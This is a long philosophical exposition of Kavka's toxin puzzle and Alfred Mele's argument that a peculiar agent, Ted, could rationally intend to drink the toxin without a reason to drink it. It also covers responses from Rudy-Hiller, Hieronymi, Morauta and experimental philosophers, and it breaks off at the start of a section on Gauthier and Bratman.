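# Mele on Kavka's Toxin Puzzle and the Rationality of Intending

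## The toxin puzzle and the question Mele asks

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of action, the study of what it is to decide, intend and act. Gregory Kavka introduced it in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who intends to drink a mildly poisonous liquid, whether or not they go on to drink it. To intend an act here is to be settled on doing it. Someone can want or hope to run a marathon, or even predict that she will, without being settled on it.

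Kavka thought an ordinary person would find the money very hard or impossible to win, and philosophers have since argued about why. Alfred Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992), used the puzzle to ask whether anyone can intend an act while convinced there will be no reason to perform it. He answered that at least one very strange person could do so rationally.

### The offer

A billionaire offers to pay someone a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner, which she has every reason to trust, will detect whether she has the intention at midnight, so bluffing would not work. She will know by 10 a.m. whether the money is in her account, hours before she would drink the toxin, and she is free to change her mind once she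 has the money.

The million looks easy to win, but she can't get it by planning to leave the toxin alone. If that is her plan at midnight, she is not settled on drinking, and the scanner will detect no intention to drink. Perhaps, then, she should really drink it, since a fortune is worth a day of sickness. Yet drinking it can't earn her the money, because by the afternoon the bank will already have credited her account or not.

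So she tries to intend tonight and then change her mind after midnight. This also fails, and more willpower would not help, because a plan to drop the intention before the afternoon is a plan not to drink. At most, Kavka writes, she intends to intend. The contract does allow a change of mind, and a person who was settled on drinking at midnight might reconsider the next morning. But she cannot be settled on drinking at midnight if she already plans to change her mind.

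Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that she bind herself to drink the toxin. She could promise to drink it to someone who would never release her from the promise. She could also sign an agreement giving all her assets, including the million, to her least favorite political party if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Any of these would probably work, because each would give her a strong reason to drink tomorrow, and she could then intend to drink as easily as people intend to go to the dentist. Her daughter, a lawyer, reads the contract and finds that the billionaire has forbidden such outside incentives, as well as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention and forgetting the main facts of the situation.

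A promise to herself might help if she took pride in never releasing herself from such promises, but Kavka stipulates that she does not. Near midnight she looks for evidence that drinking is necessary after all. Kavka alludes here to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, depending on its forecast of the player's choice. If earlier recipients of the offer had won the million when and only when they drank, she might persuade herself that the same held for her, but there is no such record. She ends the evening gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the toxin.

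Dread of the toxin does not explain her trouble. She would drink it without hesitation if drinking it were what earned the million.

### Reasons to act and reasons to intend

A reason for action is something about an act or its results that counts, for the agent, in favour of doing it. A reason to intend is something that counts in favour of having an intention. Usually the same consideration is both. Healthy teeth, for example, are a reason to go to the dentist and therefore also a reason to intend to go. But the billionaire's million is a reason to intend to drink the toxin without being a reason to drink it.

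People also have reasons to intend in ordinary life. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, takes an example from the philosopher Randolph Clarke: a person torn between two courses of action may settle on one now, simply to get the question out of her mind and carry on with important work. The peace of mind is a reason for having an intention, and it seems able to move people. But in a case like that there is presumably some reason to perform each of the acts being considered, whereas there is no reason to drink the toxin.

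The toxin puzzle grew out of Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), which considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out. That intention is conditional on being attacked, and the toxin puzzle raises the same difficulty for an unconditional intention.

The first of Kavka's two conclusions from the puzzle concerns what intentions are. If they were commands that people give themselves, or acts of will entirely under their control, the recipient would only need to issue the command at midnight. Kavka proposes instead that intentions are "dispositions to act which are based on reasons to act". On this view they are only partly voluntary, much as beliefs are. Nobody can come to believe that the moon is hollow because someone offers to pay for the belief, since the payment is not evidence about the moon. Similarly,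 Kavka holds that the million is not a reason to drink the toxin, so an intention to drink it can't be based on the million.

Kavka qualified this by saying that the recipient cannot intend to drink without a reason, "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act". In the deterrence paper he had already granted that people sometimes intend and do things for no reason without being irrational, but he thought it irrational to intend something for no reason when there are significant reasons against it. Here, the day of sickness provides those reasons. If the vial had held water, the recipient could perhaps have just picked drinking it, as people pick one of two identical tins from a shelf. Kavka's article therefore contains both a bold claim, which Mele attacks, that intentions as such rest on reasons for the intended act, and a more cautious claim about acts that the agent has good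 reason to avoid.

Kavka also concludes that people judge an intention both by the effects of having it and by whether the intended act would be rational. The deterrence paper explains why both standards apply: a deliberately formed intention is the end of one act, forming it, and the beginning of another, carrying it out. The two standards nearly always agree. When they conflict, the recipient can't keep her actions, intentions and beliefs all rational. She might form the intention and act on it, making herself sick for nothing. She might fail to form it because she sees no good reason to drink the toxin, and so lose a million dollars. Or she might impair her own judgment, for instance by talking herself into the false belief that she must drink to be paid.

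### Condition C

Most writers on the puzzle asked what it would be rational for the recipient to intend. David Gauthier and Michael Bratman, two philosophers of practical reason, gave the best-known answers, and Mele criticised Gauthier's in a later paper, *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996). In 1992 Mele asked the more basic question of whether the recipient could form an intention to drink the toxin at all. Specifically, he asked whether someone who is sure at midnight that she will have no reason to drink it the next day can still be settled on drinking it.

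Mele adds a rule to the contract, which he calls condition C, to keep attention on that question. The billionaire pays only if the person intends to drink the toxin while convinced that there will be no reason to drink it.

Kavka's list of forbidden devices rules out certain ways of forming the intention, while Condition C restricts the winner's state of mind at midnight, however she formed the intention. The two overlap: Kavka's list forbids side bets, and a side bet also violates Condition C, because a person who will lose everything unless she drinks knows she has a reason to drink. But a hypnotist might conceivably implant the intention without changing her conviction that she has no reason to drink, and then only Kavka's list would rule it out.

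The condition also deals with a type of person whom Kavka had set aside by stipulation, someone with a heroic commitment to honouring her intentions, whatever they are. It seems that she could easily win by forming the intention tonight and relying on her commitment to carry her through tomorrow. Mele agrees that she might manage to intend. But then she would have a reason to drink tomorrow, consisting at least partly in her commitment to doing what she had settled on. Since she is counting on this at midnight, she is not convinced that she will have no reason to drink, unless she is deceiving herself or is muddled about what reasons are. She may therefore have the intention, but she fails condition C. We would in any case learn little about the question from her success, because she intends an act that she sees a reason to perform.

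Mele also considers whether a person could arrange to go mad overnight, so that tomorrow she drinks for no reason. He does not think this helps, because even irrational people have reasons, however bad, for what they do intentionally, and irrationality is not known to make people drink toxins by accident.

### The toxin in the tea

Accident is a more promising idea if one sets madness aside. Mele describes a man, Fred, who drinks tea every afternoon. Tonight Fred arranges for the toxin to be in tomorrow's tea. At midnight he is confident that it will be there, and equally confident that he will have forgotten about it by the afternoon. So he settles on drinking the toxin unknowingly tomorrow, while drinking his tea. He will have a reason to drink tea, because he likes it, but he knows at midnight that he will have no reason to drink the toxin. He therefore meets condition C.

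Fred does not get the money, because his plan depends on forgetting where the toxin is and the billionaire has forbidden forgetting. This hardly matters for Mele's purposes, since the rule affects whether Fred can collect the prize, not whether he had the intention. If he did have it, then some intentions do not rest on reasons for the intended act, and the bold version of Kavka's conclusion is false. That version had seemed true partly because the billionaire's rules excluded the counterexamples.

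The forgetting matters in the story because if Fred expected to remember, he would expect to pour the tea away, and he would be no better placed than anyone else to intend to drink it.

Fred seems to intend to drink the toxin, since he has arranged the tea to bring this about and would have to start again if he noticed before midnight that the vial had leaked. There is some reason to doubt this, because he will drink the toxin without knowing what he is doing. Perhaps he intends only to doctor the tea tonight, for which he has a million-dollar reason, and merely predicts the rest. But it is not odd for people to fulfil an intention without acting intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because she forgets about it. Fred's case goes further, since he plans to forget. Mele remarks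 that it also refutes the view that whoever intends to do something intends to do it intentionally.

Kavka's claim may still hold in a narrower form, in which an intention requires a reason for the act whenever carrying out the intention would mean doing the act intentionally. Fred's case is not a counterexample to this version because his drinking is unintentional.

### Two explanations of why ordinary people fail

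Kavka thinks the ordinary recipient cannot intend to drink because she sees no reason to drink. His diagnosis amounts to a reasons constraint, on which nobody can intend an act without a reason to do that act.

Mele prefers a belief constraint, on which nobody can intend an act while convinced that they will not even try to do it. (He leaves aside unconscious intentions of the sort Freud described.) The recipient of the offer is sure that tomorrow afternoon, with the money in the bank, she won't try to drink the toxin, so she cannot be settled on drinking it. Reasons still matter in this account, but indirectly. She is convinced that she won't try because she sees that she will have no reason to.

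Experiments on how people ordinarily use the word "intend" bear on both proposals. In *Toxic intentions*, Buckwalter and Turri (2024) ran three experiments based on Kavka's puzzle and found that the ordinary concept does not support a reasons constraint. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri had earlier studied belief in *Impossible Intentions*. They told 540 American adults about people such as a captured soldier who thinks it impossible to withstand torture but declares that he will. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' agreement that such a person intends to do the thing averaged 5.25, compared with 6.32 when the person thought it possible.

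These results are weaker evidence against the two constraints than they look. In a follow-up about a gifted theoretical physicist who thinks it impossible to solve a certain mathematical proof and declares that she will solve it, 62 of 66 participants chose "does intend" over "does not intend". When the alternative was that she "is only telling herself she intends", just 32 of 69 said that she actually did. Attributions of intention rose again in a third experiment, which gave stronger evidence from the agent's behaviour. But the billionaire's scanner detects the intention itself, and what people say about someone who announces an intention is an uncertain guide to whether she has it. Thinking that one will fail is also different from thinking that one will not try. The soldier is going to try, so his case is evidence against a stronger belief constraint that Mele had proposed earlier, that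 nobody can intend what they believe they probably won't do, but not against the constraint about trying.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. In *Intentions, action, and reasons*, Semerani (2025) rejects three answers. The first is the reasons answer. The second is a belief answer more demanding than Mele's, since it holds that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. The third holds that a reward for being in a certain state of mind is no real reason for an intention. She finds it puzzling that people can intend things they have reasons against, and can intend things they have no particular reason to do when the intention is rewarded, yet cannot, for the reward alone, intend something they have reasons against.

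The two constraints predict the same failure for the ordinary recipient. She has no reason to drink and is convinced that she won't try, so we can't tell from her case which of the two is stopping her. To separate them, Mele invented Ted, who knows he has no reason to drink but is not at all convinced that he won't try.

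## How one agent can intend to drink without a reason to drink

### Ted and the evil genius

Ted is the brother of Fred, the man who planned to drink the toxin in his tea. Whenever a liquid toxin is nearby, Ted ends up drinking it. At first he mistook toxins for water or iced tea. When he became more careful, he began drinking them while sleepwalking, dreaming of harmless drinks. He then discovered that an evil genius was causing this. The genius is determined that Ted will drink every toxin near him that won't kill him, and won't let Ted get rid of one in any other way. But the genius does not care how the drinking comes about. If he knows that Ted is going to drink a toxin intentionally, he does not interfere.

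The billionaire knows none of this when he offers Ted the usual million dollars. Ted expects to drink the toxin and be sick tomorrow whatever he does, so he thinks he might as well intend to drink it and collect the money. He is sure he will have no reason to drink it. He also doesn't care whether he drinks it on purpose or by accident.

But Ted could expect to drink without intending to, so Mele has to show that Ted can do more than predict what will happen to him.

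### Ted's dilemma

Ted once studied philosophy, and he remembers Donald Davidson and Alvin Goldman's thesis that a person does something intentionally only if she does it for a reason. Davidson thought exceptions were logically impossible. Since Ted will have no reason to drink the toxin, the thesis implies he won't drink it intentionally. He will drink it unintentionally, as he always does.

Fred could intend to drink the toxin while sure that he wouldn't drink it intentionally, because he planned to drink it unknowingly. Ted is also sure that he won't drink it intentionally, but he has no such plan. He would be deciding to drink it knowingly, and he doubts that anyone can form an ordinary intention while thinking that it will inevitably have no effect.

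Then Ted thinks of his sister Wilma, whose intentions each last until she either carries them out or intentionally abandons them. By Davidson and Goldman's thesis, she needs a reason to abandon one. If Wilma managed to intend to drink the toxin, she would have an excellent reason to abandon the intention in the afternoon, because doing so would spare her a day of sickness. Ted realises that his own intentions last in the same way, but that he would have no reason to abandon this one, because doing so would not spare him the sickness. So if he forms the intention tonight, he will still have it tomorrow, and he will act on it as he acts on his other intentions.

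The same thesis supports two incompatible predictions. One is that Ted will drink intentionally, because he needs a reason to abandon his intention and won't have one. The other is that he won't, because he also needs a reason to drink and won't have one.

Mele avoids the problem by keeping the claim about abandoning intentions and giving up the general thesis. This is fair in a thought experiment, where he can stipulate that Ted never drops an intention without a reason. Ted settles on drinking the toxin in his kitchen at 12:01 p.m., stirred into a milk shake to improve the taste, and feels as settled on this as he has ever felt on anything.

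The milk shake complicates the argument. If drinking on purpose lets Ted improve the taste or choose a convenient hour to fall ill, he would have a reason to do it rather than drink in his sleep. He would then fail condition C, the rule that the winner must be convinced there will be no reason to drink. The argument therefore requires Ted to be completely indifferent, as Mele stipulates.

### Why intentional action seemed to need a reason

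Giving up the thesis is only reasonable if something is wrong with the grounds for it. Mele first narrows it to avoid some easy counterexamples. People intentionally do many small things, such as the routine parts of a larger action, for which they may have no separate reason, and they knowingly bring about side effects that they don't aim at. The narrower thesis covers only acts that the agent both intends and performs intentionally, and it still rules out what Ted does. Ted then considers five assumptions that might lie behind it:

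- A1: Only a reason for the act, which the agent has at the time, can explain an intended intentional act as intentional.
- A2: Every intentional act has an explanation as intentional.
- A3: If someone consciously intends to do something there and then, and the intention leads her to do it without freakish causes or exceptional luck, she does it intentionally.
- A4: Intending an act without a reason for it must be impossible, because otherwise (given A3) the thesis might be false, and the thesis is a conceptual truth.
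- A5: Forming an intention of the kind that can produce an intentional act causally depends on having a reason for that act.

A1 and A2 together imply the thesis. Ted accepts A2, but A3 makes him doubt A1. If a suitable intention is enough to make the resulting act intentional, someone who formed such an intention without a reason for the act could also perform the act intentionally without one. The intention alone would explain the act. To defend A1, one has to show that nobody can form such an intention without a reason for the act. A4 can't be used to show this because it assumes the thesis, so only A5 is left.

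Mele thinks A5 is true of normal agents. A normal person who sees a reason against drinking and none for it will be convinced that drinking is not a real option for her. While she is convinced of this, the prospect of the million cannot motivate her to intend to drink. Ted, though, is going to drink anyway. The only open question is whether he will do it intentionally, and since he is indifferent about that, nothing prevents the prospect of the million from motivating him to intend to drink.

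Mele compares Ted's case to picking. A shopper facing two equally good tins can toss a coin and take the left one. In picking, she forms an intention, and the coin can settle her on the left tin even though its landing heads is no reason to prefer that tin. Mele argues that if a coin can do this, a million dollars can settle Ted on drinking intentionally.

As Mele notes, the shopper has a reason to take each of the tins, whereas Ted has no reason to drink, intentionally or unintentionally. Nor can Ted pick drinking unintentionally, which is what happens to him if he forms no intention. A defender of A5 could therefore reply that people always have a reason for the act when they pick, and that coin tosses are no evidence of what happens without one. The comparison does establish that something that does not favour an act can finally prompt the intention to do it. The rest of Mele's argument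 depends on his account of why A5 holds for normal agents. If the lack of a reason stops them only by making the act seem out of the question, it should not stop Ted.

### Intending the inevitable

Some philosophers, including Alan Donagan, hold that anyone who intends something presumes that more than one course of action is open to her. Ted is sure that he will drink, so perhaps he can only predict it rather than intend it. Mele answers that two courses are open to Ted, drinking intentionally and drinking unintentionally, and that Ted believes the choice between them is his. The genius also does not intervene if Ted is going to drink intentionally, so Ted's own intention would then cause him to drink.

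Rudy-Hiller accepts this answer but worries that such a contrived case won't persuade doubters, so he offers a more realistic one. Laura has Tourette's syndrome, and during boring philosophy talks her urge to curse grows until she curses unintentionally. During one such talk, the room is too crowded for her to leave, and she can tell that she will start within a minute. She decides to shout a curse immediately, perhaps to gain a sense of control or to make the talk stop at a suitable point, and does so. She seems to have intended to do what she believed she would do anyway. Rudy-Hiller thinks people can intend an act they regard as inevitable, provided they don't think it inevitable that they will do it unintentionally.

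Laura's case is easier to believe than Ted's, but it supports less. Cursing now is arguably a different act from cursing in a minute, and only the later curse was inevitable. She also has reasons to curse now, so she is not a second example of someone who intends an act without a reason for it.

### Is the intention itself a reason?

Ted's intention to drink might itself be a reason for him to drink. If so, he could foresee at midnight that he would have this reason, and he would fail condition C.

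Mele replies that if someone asked why he turned on his computer, he could say that he intended to. This would show that he didn't do it by accident, but it would not give his reason, which was that he wanted to show his daughter how the computer worked. He does allow that if someone intends to do what is right as an end in itself, that intention is perhaps a reason for doing what is right. But Ted does not regard drinking the toxin as an end in itself or as a means to anything he wants.

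### What stops everyone else

If Ted can form the intention, the reasons constraint does not hold for all possible agents. The belief constraint is consistent with both cases, since the ordinary recipient is convinced that she won't try to drink, while Ted expects that he would keep the intention and act on it. The genius alone would not have given Ted this expectation, because a man who merely expected to drink in his sleep could be sure that he would never try to drink.

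Mele thinks most of Davidson's picture can stay. People normally carry out an intention as a means to some end, as part of an end, or as an end in itself, and in each case they have a reason for what they do. Ted's drinking fits none of these descriptions. Mele concludes that exceptions occur only when agents are convinced that they will do the thing whether or not they intend to.

Kavka suggested to Mele that nuclear deterrence might be a less fanciful example. A president might be convinced that his country would retaliate after a large nuclear attack whatever he tried to do, because the surviving generals would ignore an order to hold back. If he saw a benefit in forming and announcing an intention to retaliate, but none in retaliating, he might form that intention the way Ted forms his. The parallel is loose, since the generals' retaliation would not obviously be the president's own act.

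None of this proves the belief constraint. Ted differs from ordinary people in several ways, so a different constraint might also explain why he succeeds where they fail.

### Rudy-Hiller's alternative

Rudy-Hiller agrees that Ted can form the intention and that nothing would justify drinking the toxin. But what moves a person to act, which philosophers call a motivating reason, can explain the act without justifying it. Learning the motive for a terrible crime, for example, helps people understand the crime but does not make them think it was justified. Rudy-Hiller proposes that nobody can intend an act while believing that they will have no motivating reason that could explain their doing it intentionally.

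On this account, Ted's motivating reason for drinking is that he has formed an intention to drink and has no reason to revoke it. Davidson's standard explanation of an action cites a desire and a belief. The explanation of Ted's action cites his intention instead of a desire, along with his belief that the liquid in front of him is toxin. At midnight Ted can foresee that he will be able to say why he is drinking, so he isn't convinced that he won't try. Ordinary people can foresee that they would have no answer. Rudy-Hiller concludes that his principle is more basic than Mele's belief constraint, since Ted satisfies the constraint because he satisfies the principle.

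His case for the principle has two parts. First, weak-willed people and people who knowingly pursue something bad intend to do things they don't consider justified, so intending can't require a belief that the act is justified. Second, people who have formed an intention can still notice when what they are about to do makes no sense in terms of their own motives. If Ted thought that his strange affliction was the whole explanation of his future drinking, he could only predict that he would drink, not intend to. The affliction does help him form the intention, because it ensures that he will have no reason to revoke it. Rudy-Hiller compares the affliction to a program that an academic called Myrna installs to block her email for hours at a time. The program lets her form reliable intentions to meet her deadlines, but it is not her reason for meeting them.

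Whether this undercuts Mele depends on what he meant by a reason. Rudy-Hiller takes him to be talking only about reasons that justify, including in condition C, so that Ted can have a motivating reason and still win. That reading is doubtful, because Davidson and Goldman's thesis concerns the reasons that explain why people act, and Mele discusses it as a thesis about explanation. If Ted's intention is a reason of that kind, he drinks for a reason after all and is not a counterexample to the thesis. He could also foresee this reason at midnight, which would put the million at risk. Losing the counterexample would be a real loss to Mele, who found the failure of the thesis the most striking result of his paper.

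But the thesis then becomes nearly empty. If an intention to do something can be the reason for doing it, everyone who carries out an intention has a reason. The computer example illustrates the same point. That Ted intended to drink and had no reason to stop explains why he didn't stop, but not what he was drinking for. Rudy-Hiller grants that Ted was not drinking for the sake of anything. He thinks this occasionally happens to ordinary people too, when they do something out of sheer wilfulness, merely because they have decided to. The two philosophers therefore agree about nearly everything in Ted's case except whether to call his intention a reason.

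The new principle also adds little to the explanation of why an ordinary recipient of the offer fails to form the intention. Unlike Ted, she can't count on her intention to supply a motive, presumably because she expects to abandon the intention before the afternoon. But this is very close to being convinced that she won't try to drink, which was Mele's explanation.

The two constraints do differ in other cases. Suppose a man would love to jump from a high diving board but is convinced that he will lose his nerve and never even climb the ladder. He expects to have a motive for jumping, so Rudy-Hiller's principle allows him to intend to jump, while the belief constraint does not. It seems more natural to say that he wishes he would jump, or hopes to. If so, Mele's constraint on beliefs about trying is not just a consequence of a deeper constraint about motives. Rudy-Hiller leaves open whether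 anyone can intend to do what they are convinced they won't even try to do.

### The ordinary concept of intention

Mele and Rudy-Hiller both think that ordinary people could not win the million. The three experiments in "Toxic intentions" suggest that ordinary people might disagree. In them, Buckwalter and Turri tested pure voluntarism, the view that people have the same voluntary control over their intentions as over their decisions. Participants considered someone who said he chose to intend something, such as drinking a toxic chemical. They denied that he had a good reason to do it but still judged that he intended to do it and that his intention was voluntary. The results also suggested that people regard intentions as no less voluntary than decisions.

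The later study of impossible tasks by Buckwalter and colleagues found something similar. When a character such as the captured soldier thought his task impossible, participants' agreement that it was up to him whether he intended to do it averaged 5.28 on the seven-point scale. Agreement that he had decided to do it averaged 5.44. When the character thought the task possible, the averages were 5.78 and 6.09.

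Participants said that the man intended to drink, which counts against the view that having a good reason for an act is part of what people ordinarily mean by intending it. Mele has to take this evidence seriously because he says in a later work, which Buckwalter and colleagues quote, that common-sense judgments about particular cases should anchor an account of intentional action.

But the participants denied only that the man had a *good* reason to drink. They may have thought that he had a bad one, or at least a motive, which is all that Rudy-Hiller requires. Someone can also lack a good reason to drink without being convinced that he won't try, so the finding doesn't count against the belief constraint.

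People may also have taken the man at his word. Buckwalter and colleagues considered this possibility when participants' verdicts on the physicist changed with the wording of the question. Participants who said she had the intention under the plainer wording may just have been adopting her own view of herself. Alternatively, people may think that someone can intend the impossible but that it is irrational to do so, and may charitably decline to ascribe such an intention to her without stronger evidence. Even if the ordinary concept of intention allows people to intend whatever they choose, they could be wrong about how much control they have over their intentions, and asking them about a character in a story would not reveal the mistake.

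## Whether the intention and the drinking are rational

Even if Ted can intend to drink the toxin, the intention may not be rational. Mele asks separately whether it was rational for Ted to form the intention at midnight, to still have it the next afternoon, and to drink the toxin. The answers differ, largely because the million dollars stops being a reason for the intention once the billionaire has paid.

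### Forming the intention

At midnight, the million gives Ted an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin. Most people would also have a reason not to intend this, since people usually do what they intend to do. Ted has little or no such reason, because the evil genius will make him drink in any case. Mele concludes that, other things being equal, it is rational for Ted to form the intention.

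This argument is based on what Ted gains and loses from having the intention. By that standard, an ordinary person who somehow formed the intention would also do well, since a million dollars outweighs a day of sickness. But Kavka thought that people also judge an intention by whether the intended act would be rational. The ordinary person does badly by this second standard, because she could avoid the sickness and would gain nothing by drinking. Whether Ted fails by it too depends on what is true of him the next day.

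### Keeping the intention

By the afternoon the money is in Ted's account, and Mele grants that Ted no longer has a reason to intend to drink the toxin. Ted may even have a reason not to intend to, because he knows it will make him ill and he would rather avoid that. If this is a reason to drop his intention, it is irrational for him to keep it. Such a reason would also threaten Mele's claim that Ted can form the intention at all, because Ted could have foreseen at midnight that he would have a reason to change his mind.

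To show that Ted has no such reason, Mele introduces Sam, who wants to win a million dollars and believes he can do so only by swimming the English Channel, starting immediately. Sam knows he can't swim. Does he have a reason to swim the Channel?

Mele expects people to disagree about whether Sam has a reason to swim the Channel. Those who think he has none can appeal to a principle Mele finds plausible: anyone who has a reason to do something has a reason to try to do it, unless she believes trying would make her less likely to succeed (as it might for someone trying to fall asleep). Sam has no reason to try, since he is sure he would fail and there is no prize for trying. It follows that he has no reason to swim the Channel, though he would gain one if he came to think he had a chance. Mele calls this an "ability-sensitive" conception of having a reason.

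On this conception, Ted has no reason not to drink the toxin, because he is convinced that he can't avoid drinking it. Mele argues that Ted therefore has no reason to revise his intention to drink, since any such reason would have to come from a reason not to drink. When people have no reason to intend to do something, it is normally reasonable for them not to intend it, but they normally have no such intention to revise. Ted's case is different because he already has the intention.

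Others will say that the million dollars does give Sam a reason to swim the Channel, even though he can't do it. On their conception, Ted has a reason not to drink. Mele replies that Sam would still have no reason to *intend* to swim, because the intention could at most start him on an attempt that he knows will fail. Similarly, Ted would achieve nothing by intending not to drink, or by giving up his intention to drink, since he will drink no matter what he intends. So on this conception too, he has no reason to drop his intention to drink.

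Mele's verdict is that Ted is "simply stuck with it". Having the intention in the afternoon is neither positively rational nor positively irrational.

Losing one's reason for an intention need not itself be a good reason to give it up. A woman on her way out to buy milk who finds a full bottle in the fridge should stay at home because the walk would now be wasted effort. Ted has no such reason to change his mind, since doing so would save him nothing.

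Gilbert Harman's principle of conservatism supports a more favourable verdict. Harman held that people are justified in continuing to accept something "in the absence of a special reason not to", and he applied this to intentions as well as beliefs. If he is right, Ted is justified in keeping his intention after it has stopped being useful. Mele mentions the principle in his notes but does not rely on it. His defence of Ted's claim to the money requires only that Ted will have no reason to change his mind.

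### Drinking the toxin

Ted has no reason to drink the toxin. On the ability-sensitive conception of reasons, he has no reason not to drink it either, so his drinking is not positively irrational. On the other conception, he does have a reason not to drink, and one could call his drinking irrational because he does it intentionally with a reason against it and none for it. Mele has no objection to this as long as people keep in mind what they mean by a reason. In this sense, Ted can have a reason even if it would be pointless for him to try to act on it, and it isn't irrational to refrain from attempts that one knows to be pointless.

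Calling the drinking irrational in this sense is a weak criticism, because Ted's only alternative was to drink the same toxin unintentionally and be just as ill. An ordinary person who drank it would deserve stronger criticism, since she could have left it alone. Rudy-Hiller thinks Ted's case casts doubt on Bratman's linking principle, because Ted rationally forms an intention that is not straightforwardly rational to carry out.

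### The president and his generals

Kavka's president is convinced that his generals would retaliate whatever he ordered. Mele thinks that it could likewise be rational for the president to intend nuclear retaliation in order to deter an attack. If an attack came anyway, the intention would have failed and he would have no further use for it, but giving it up would not save anyone. Rudy-Hiller takes the example to show that even ordinary people can rationally intend something that they have no justifying reason to do.

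But the president has much more to lose than Ted if he is wrong. If the genius had lost interest in Ted, Ted's intention would make him sick for a day. If the generals would in fact have obeyed an order to hold back, the president's intention could lead to a retaliation he might have prevented. So he needs very good grounds for his conviction before he can rationally treat the intention as harmless.

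The president's gain from intending to retaliate is also less obvious. The billionaire pays for the intention itself, whereas an enemy who knew about the generals would expect retaliation whatever the president intended. The intention adds to deterrence only if the enemy can tell whether the president is bluffing and doubts that the generals would retaliate on their own.

### Whether a prize is a proper reason to intend

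Mele's first verdict assumes that the million is a reason for Ted to intend to drink. Some philosophers deny that a reward for having an intention is a proper reason to have it.

In *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), Pamela Hieronymi compares intention with belief, as Kavka did. Suppose a witness is a terrible liar and could save her life only by believing that the butler did it. This could convince her that the belief would be good to have, but not that the butler did it.

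Hieronymi thinks the same is true of intentions. Someone forms an intention to do something by settling whether to do it, so the right kind of reason for the intention bears on that question. The million bears only on whether the intention would be good to have. A person who finds it convincing will conclude that it would be good to intend to drink, and she may look for ways to make herself intend it, but drawing that conclusion won't give her the intention. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Hieronymi gives the example of someone whose partner is unhappy that he has no intention of marrying. He would gladly have the intention to please his partner, as long as he never had to go through with the wedding, but he can't acquire it just by deciding to. Rudy-Hiller attributes the same general view to Nishi Shah.

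Randolph Clarke and James Morauta defend the opposite view. Morauta (2010), in *In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend*, reconstructs the case against such reasons as an argument with two premises:

- If something is a reason for a person to intend an act, she could intend the act for that reason.
- Nobody can intend an act for something that is not a reason to perform the act.

Morauta has doubts about the first premise. Suppose a man who loves surprise parties has one waiting for him next door. The party seems to be a reason for him to go there, but he can't go for that reason, because if he knew about the party it would not be a surprise. Morauta objects mainly to the second premise. A woman could intend to drink a beer because it is Tuesday, if she wrongly thought this was a reason to drink it. The premise is more plausible if it covers only considerations that the person does not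 regard as reasons for the act, but Morauta thinks it is still false.

Morauta considers the toxin puzzle a poor test, because people have strong reasons not to drink the toxin and tend to believe that they won't, and either fact might explain why they fail to form the intention. So he describes a billionaire who offers him a million dollars if, thirty seconds from now, he intends to raise his arm thirty seconds after that. She will pay before he is due to raise it. Morauta is fairly sure that he could form this intention for the money, perhaps with a little psychological training, and quite sure that someone could.

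He also gives an everyday case like Clarke's, in which Claire could get back to work if she stopped dithering between a film and dinner with her friends. Deciding on the film would also let her buy cheap tickets in advance and warn her friends not to cook for her.

Morauta relies more on Claire's case than on the arm-raising one, but Hieronymi can explain Claire's case more easily. Claire would get back to work just as quickly if she decided on dinner. Her work is therefore a reason to make up her mind, and she can still settle what to do by thinking about the film and the dinner. Morauta replies that if a general incentive to decide can provide a reason for a particular intention, it is hard to see why a prize for one intention could not. But Hieronymi can deny that the general incentive provides such a reason.

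The arm-raising case is harder for her, though she has a possible answer. She imagines a researcher with a reliable intention detector who asks her to intend to drink a glass of water. She says she would drink the water, and her reason would be that deciding to drink produces the intention the researcher wants. The million might similarly become a reason to raise one's arm. But raising the arm can't affect a payment the billionaire has already made, so Morauta seems right that only the intention earns the money. The remaining disagreement is over whether a person who sees this could still settle on raising her arm, and Morauta admits he isn't completely sure about his own case.

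If she could, that would help Mele considerably. Like Ted, she would have no reason to do what she intended and, on the ability-sensitive conception, no reason not to do it.

Morauta adds that intending something for a reward does not by itself make a person irrational. He imagines Emily, who intends to drink the toxin for the prize while believing that she ought not to drink it. She is irrational because she intends to do what she thinks she ought not to do, not because of her motive. Ted would be open to the same criticism if he believed that he ought not to drink, but he can reasonably deny that he ought not to, since he has no way of avoiding drinking.

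Mele's first verdict depends on this dispute. If Hieronymi is right, the million is the wrong kind of reason for Ted's intention, and he could not form the intention just by being convinced that it would pay. She allows that a useful belief can be "justified" in a derivative sense, as sleeping or falling in love might be, when a person has good reason to bring it about. Ted's intention could be justified in that sense, since he would have good reason to get himself to intend to drink, but Mele claims more for him than this.

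The verdict on the drinking does not depend on the dispute, because the prize is already settled by then. The verdict on keeping the intention does not depend on it either, provided that Mele uses the ability-sensitive conception, on which Ted has no reason not to drink. On the other conception, Ted has a reason not to drink, but Mele says it is no reason to drop the intention, because dropping it would be pointless. That is a judgment about whether the intention is useful, which Hieronymi thinks is the wrong kind of consideration. She could say that whatever counts against drinking also counts against intending to drink.

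## Gauthier, Bratman and the choice of policies

Mele thinks it is rational for Ted to form the intention to drink the toxin, although he has no reason to drink it. Gauthier and Bratman, who write about ordinary people, tie the rationality of intending more closely to the rationality of acting. Both accept the linking principle, the claim that it is rational to form an intention only if one expects that carrying it out will be rational, but they reach opposite conclusions. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that it is rational for an ordinary person to commit herself to drinking, and therefore rational to drink. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, argues that drinking would not be rational, so an ordinary person can't rationally intend to drink.

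### A reason to drink

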